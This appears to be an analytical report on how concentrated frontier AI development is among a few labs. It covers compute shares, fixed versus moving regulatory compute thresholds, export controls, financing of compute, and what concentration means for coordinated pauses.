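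The study has no data on compute, so it can't show that developers with less of it are the ones catching up. Raman and colleagues also don't claim that competition on the leaderboard caused the convergence. Part of the cause may be the questions people ask. If most are easy enough for both models to answer well, votes split almost evenly and the ratings converge, even if one model is much better at hard problems. That would explain why models have converged on LM Arena since 2024 while the gap between open and closed models on the ECI, which includes much harder tests, has stayed about the same or grown slightly.

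## How concentrated is frontier development, and is it becoming more so?

Only about five developers, all American-owned, are known to have trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. By the best estimates, those five used a little under 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. Computing power is spread fairly evenly among them, and their relative shares hardly changed during the year. The evidence points to a widening gap between these five and all other developers, but not to one lab pulling ahead of the other four.

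### How many developers are near the record

The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of training runs at or above 1e25 FLOP come from twelve developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection AI and Z.ai have two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each. Twelve may be too low, because Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22 models that probably fall below the threshold. But the list is cumulative, so a company stays on it even if it never trains another large model.

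Far fewer developers are close to the record. The table below counts those whose largest run used at least a tenth of the record compute, based on the estimates in the mid-2025 list.

| Date | Record (FLOP) | A tenth of the record | Developers at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5.0e25 | 5.0e24 | at least 12 |
| February 2025, on the day of Grok-3's release | 4.6e26 | 4.6e25 | 2 (xAI and Google) |
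| End of May 2025 | 4.6e26 | 4.6e25 | 5 (also OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic) |

The October 2024 count includes Alibaba, whose Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9e24 FLOP, but not Huawei, which had not yet released Pangu Ultra. When Grok-3 then raised the maximum training compute, ten developers fell more than tenfold behind in a single day. Three of them were back within tenfold by May.

The count of five could easily change. Meta qualifies only through Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, and Google only through a 2023 model trained with 9.2 times less compute than Grok-3. The count also depends on uncertain compute estimates. If a later estimate of 3.5e26 FLOP for Grok-3 is right, and so are the other figures on the list, six developers were within tenfold on the day it came out, though Anthropic and Z.ai were barely inside that range. Google has probably trained a model with much more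 compute since 2023, so its place in the group is safer than the published figure suggests.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) measures concentration differently, as the largest run's share of all the compute that went into notable models in a given year. If that share is 50%, at most two developers could train at that scale, and if it is 5%, up to twenty could. The share shows no clear trend. It was 46% in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, then 15% in 2022, 37% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024.

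Kumar and Manning expected the number of developers at the largest scale to grow, and pointed to xAI, Inflection AI and Mistral as recent arrivals. Of the three, only xAI has stayed near the record. By May 2025, Mistral's largest known run was 22 times smaller than Grok-3, and Inflection AI's was 46 times smaller.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Laws that single out the largest models have used fixed training-compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses 1e26, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The Biden administration also chose 1e26 for its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025. According to published estimates, only OpenAI and xAI have clearly passed 1e26 FLOP, though Anthropic may have done so with Claude Opus 4. At least twelve developers have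 passed the European threshold.

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast how many more by projecting the world's AI compute and dividing it among models. They assumed the total would grow about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4x and 6.3x). They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided this training share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute accounted for 90% of the training total.

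The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, while the last counts only each year's new models.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1e25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 1e26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 1e27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
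| Within tenfold of the record, that year only | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover about 15 new models every year, while the fixed European threshold would cover 48 new ones in 2028 alone. Kumar and Manning describe a moving threshold in which a regulator would look up the largest existing model every three months and apply extra reporting duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute.

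Epoch AI made a similar projection a month later using a different method. It extrapolated the size of the largest run from trends in investment, chip performance and training time, then assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as they had been since 2010. It expected about 10 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and 80 by 2028. For 2030, it projected 235 if past trends continued, 61 if investment stalled, and 528 if AI proved very profitable and many companies joined in.

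The two projections differ more on how many models will be near the frontier. Epoch AI expected the number of models near the largest run to grow 11% a year and reach 11 in 2030, which implies six or seven in 2025. Its pessimistic scenario, in which only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level, has three such models, the same as the median for past years. Its optimistic scenario has 56.

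The results for 2025 seem to fit the lower estimate better. Seven models announced that year have published estimates within a factor of ten of the record at the time: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, GPT-5 and the unfinished Behemoth. Seven is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, but several strong candidates, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, have no estimate, so the true number could easily be ten or more. Kumar and Manning find it somewhat reassuring that their intervals contain every count they checked for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak support because they had fitted their model to data from the same years.

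Neither projection covers the number of developers. Fifteen models a year could come from five labs that release three each or from fifteen labs that release one. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. The totals also don't equal the number of models a law would cover. For instance, Kumar and Manning note that the AI Act does not apply to models sold only in China but could apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

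To set a threshold relative to the largest training run, a regulator has to know how large that run is, and outsiders mostly haven't known since mid-2025. One unusually large run would also release other developers from the rules, as the drop from twelve developers to two in February 2025 shows. And a model doesn't become safer because a rival has trained a bigger one. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether a model's risks come from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

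A fixed threshold, by contrast, covers more and more models that are ordinary by the standards of the day, while the models it misses also become more capable. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After three years, a model just under the threshold could therefore be as capable as one that would have taken 6 to 150 times as much compute when the threshold was set. The European Commission's AI Office can move its threshold up or down, so it could compromise between the two approaches.

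### How evenly the five labs share their computing power

Counting developers ignores how much larger some are than others. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure the concentration of a market, takes this into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index, H, is 1 if one developer has everything and 1/n if n developers have equal shares. Its reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same value.

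Applied to Epoch AI's chip estimates for the end of 2025, the formula gives

0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² = 0.22

or the equivalent of about 4.5 equal-sized labs. The table compares this with the end of 2024, for which Epoch AI has rougher estimates.

| Lab | Share of the five labs' total, Dec 2024 | Share, Dec 2025 | Growth of its fleet in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26% | 28% | 4.5x |
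| Google DeepMind | 29% | 26% | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 14% | 19% | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 17% | 16% | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 14% | 10% | 3.0x |
| Herfindahl index | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |

The index stayed the same because two changes cancelled out. SpaceXAI fell further behind, but Anthropic, which had been one of the smallest labs, moved towards the middle. An error in a single estimate would not change the result much. If DeepMind's fleet were at the top of its 90% interval, the index would rise only to about 0.25, the value for four labs of equal size.

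With five labs, the index can't fall below 0.20, so a value of 0.22 means only that the five are close to equal. It is a poor measure of concentration in the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest developers based in the United States. It leaves out the leading Chinese labs and smaller Western developers such as Mistral. Epoch AI also knows little about the computing power of Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI teams.

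Adding the missing developers would lower the index, though probably not by much. If five Chinese labs had 200,000 H100e each, for example, the index would be 0.17, equivalent to six equal-sized labs. A hundred small developers with a few thousand chips each would barely change it, because squaring the shares gives them almost no weight. The index is therefore reasonable for studying who can train the largest models, but a poor guide to how many people can do useful AI research.

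### The five labs' share of the world's chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running, because data centers need time to install them. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months, which leaves 16 million in operation. The five labs' 6.1 million would be 38% of that. With a delay of six months, only about 12 million were running, and the share would be closer to half. (A longer delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, so the share would probably stay below 50%.)

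OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's running AI chips. Epoch AI suggests that much of what the five labs did not use went to smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as recommender systems, image and video generators, and models for biology.

The five labs' combined share of the world's AI chips grew by about 40% in 2025, as their fleets grew 4.2-fold in total while the world's stock roughly tripled. The 40% figure is imprecise because the 2024 data are rough. For example, the estimate of DeepMind's 2024 fleet relies on what Epoch AI calls "a fairly unprincipled guess" about how Google divided its chips.

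Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All of them except Meta rent out chips on a large scale, so OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few suppliers, some of which also compete with them.

### Why the gap may widen

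OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the leading labs' computing power keeps growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, they will use a growing share of that stock. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI chips. If their fleets grow fourfold a year and the world's stock grows threefold, their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five.

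The growth rates in this example date from May 2026, and more recent figures point to slower growth in the world's supply. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI warns that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The table works out the same illustration for other growth rates:

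years to double the share = ln(2) / ln(labs' growth ÷ world's growth)

| Yearly growth of the two labs | Yearly growth of the world's stock | Years until their share doubles to 40% | Years until it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3x | 2.5x | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Small differences in growth rates change the date by years, so the example is more useful for showing how quickly the shares could shift than as a forecast. Whatever the growth rates, the trend can't continue for long, because no developer can use more than the total supply of chips.

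The leaders' demand makes computing more expensive for everyone else. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. After that rise, a small developer with a fixed budget could buy almost a quarter less computing.

Chinese developers also face US restrictions, in place since 2022, on exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

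Smuggling adds substantially to China's AI computing power but doesn't close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total at the time. That total was around 2 million H100e, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used.

China's own chip production is too small to make up for the missing imports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei plans large improvements, but the export controls limit the methods that would help it most.

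Epoch AI also examined a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and put its capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data center in the world. Colossus 2 had roughly 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026 and may have 1.8 million by early 2027, so 7% is about 77,000 to 126,000 H100e. At the chips' rated speed, that is enough to repeat Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in three to four and a half months, though Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice. Chinese labs can probably still do a run of that size despite the export controls, which have a greater effect on how many experiments they can do and how many users they can serve at the same time.

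A newer reason to expect a widening gap is that AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents (models that write and run programs on their own) by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month. Growth that fast can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. But if these agents speed up research, a leading lab could extend its lead by keeping its best model to itself for a few months, because it would have better agents than its rivals and the chips to run more of them. The size of this effect is unknown, since spending doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

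### Why it may narrow

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab catching up. Its compute fleet grew from 54% of the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 to 68% a year later. Its revenue was far below OpenAI's in 2024 but nearly matched it by 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic spends 57% as much on compute as OpenAI in 2026, and the growth rates that Epoch AI reports continue (4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI), it will catch up in about two years.

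But Anthropic's rise would not make the field less concentrated, although it would make first place more contested. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadrupled their fleets in a year while DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI only doubled theirs, fewer labs could compete for first place. The Herfindahl index for the five would rise from 0.22 to 0.26, equivalent to 3.8 equal-sized labs.

Renting makes a lead in hardware easier to lose. The record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and has been held at different times by sites built for xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows that a lab that falls behind can rent its computing power to a rival within months. SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, for $150 million a month. Well-funded newcomers can afford that price,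 but most universities and start-ups cannot.

Borrowing has also become easier, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes in a case study of Anthropic. The company announced a $50 billion programme of data centers and chips in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Anthropic did not need to raise the money itself because investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and another $15.2 billion to companies that build the data centers. Anthropic's payments for chips and space repay the loans.

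Investors accepted this partly because larger companies took on some of the risk. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that money earns 5.75% interest, while lenders without Broadcom's protection receive 8.5%, partly because they are also repaid last. A developer can reach the largest scale without being rich, as long as a rich supplier expects to profit from its growth. Such suppliers are likely to prefer labs that already have a leading model. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028, and the customers they name are Anthropic and OpenAI.

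Spending limits could also slow the leaders. Yearly investment in AI data centers and chips was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the top labs use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that to keep growing 4x a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. Three doublings would raise yearly investment from $1 trillion to $8 trillion, around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

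These two analyses reach different conclusions about whether money is a limit because they cover different periods. The leading labs can rely on borrowing for the next year or two, and the limit on total investment will constrain them only once they can no longer increase their share. Until then, they can keep outgrowing everyone else. Afterwards, the gap would stop widening, but it would close only if followers grew faster than the total supply.

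Chinese chip production could narrow the gap in the long run, though little evidence so far supports this. Huawei became China's largest source of AI computing power in 2025, but mainly because tighter controls had interrupted Nvidia's sales there. Its output relative to Nvidia's is likely to fall until at least 2028. A change in American policy would have a faster effect. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China, where it had previously been allowed to sell only less advanced chips. Chinese labs also have less money to spend. The country's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI.

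The gap between the top few labs and the rest seems more likely to widen than to narrow over the next two or three years. Companies have already ordered the chips that would widen it, while most of the forces that would narrow it either help a lab that is already near the top or begin later. It is much less clear which of the top labs will lead.

### What concentration means for slowing down

If most frontier development takes place in a few labs, fewer parties have to agree to slow it down. Five labs form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while the 12 developers above 1e25 FLOP form 66. Large data centers are easier to monitor than thousands of small ones. But an agreement among the five largest labs would have covered only about 38% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a company outside the agreement could have tried to rent some of the rest.

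Chip owners are therefore important to any such agreement. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together control 71% of the total and could refuse to rent large clusters to a developer that broke the agreement. Governments have even broader reach. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so rules adopted by those two countries would cover around four-fifths of it.

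A lab can also slow down alone if it is far enough ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it no longer commits to pausing without a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a pause by one lab does little good if an equally capable rival carries on. Critics can reply that every lab in a close race could use the same argument, and then none would ever pause.

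How long a lab could pause before a rival catches up depends on the rival. If the leader stops and a follower continues at its usual pace, the follower catches up after a time equal to its capability lag. Chinese developers lagged by five to eight months in late 2025 and early 2026. The gap between the top two labs is much shorter. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points on the ECI. Open-weight models lag by eight points, or four months, which implies that a two-point lead is worth about a month. Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead by three points on Epoch AI's index of software engineering skill, so neither lab could easily claim a significant lead.

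Frontier development is now led by a few labs of similar strength. They could agree to pause more easily than a larger number of labs could, but none has enough of a lead to pause alone. A single dominant lab could, though outsiders would then depend on its willingness to do so. Export controls lengthen American labs' lead over Chinese labs, so the American labs could pause for longer if they all paused together, but the controls don't reduce competition among them.

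A lead in computing power can also outlast a lead in capability. A lab that stops training for six months can keep installing chips, and a fleet that grows 4x a year doubles in that time. When the lab resumed, it could train twice as fast. A lab worried about losing its place would therefore lose less ground by pausing. But if a pause restricts training and not chip purchases, a burst of rapid progress may follow.
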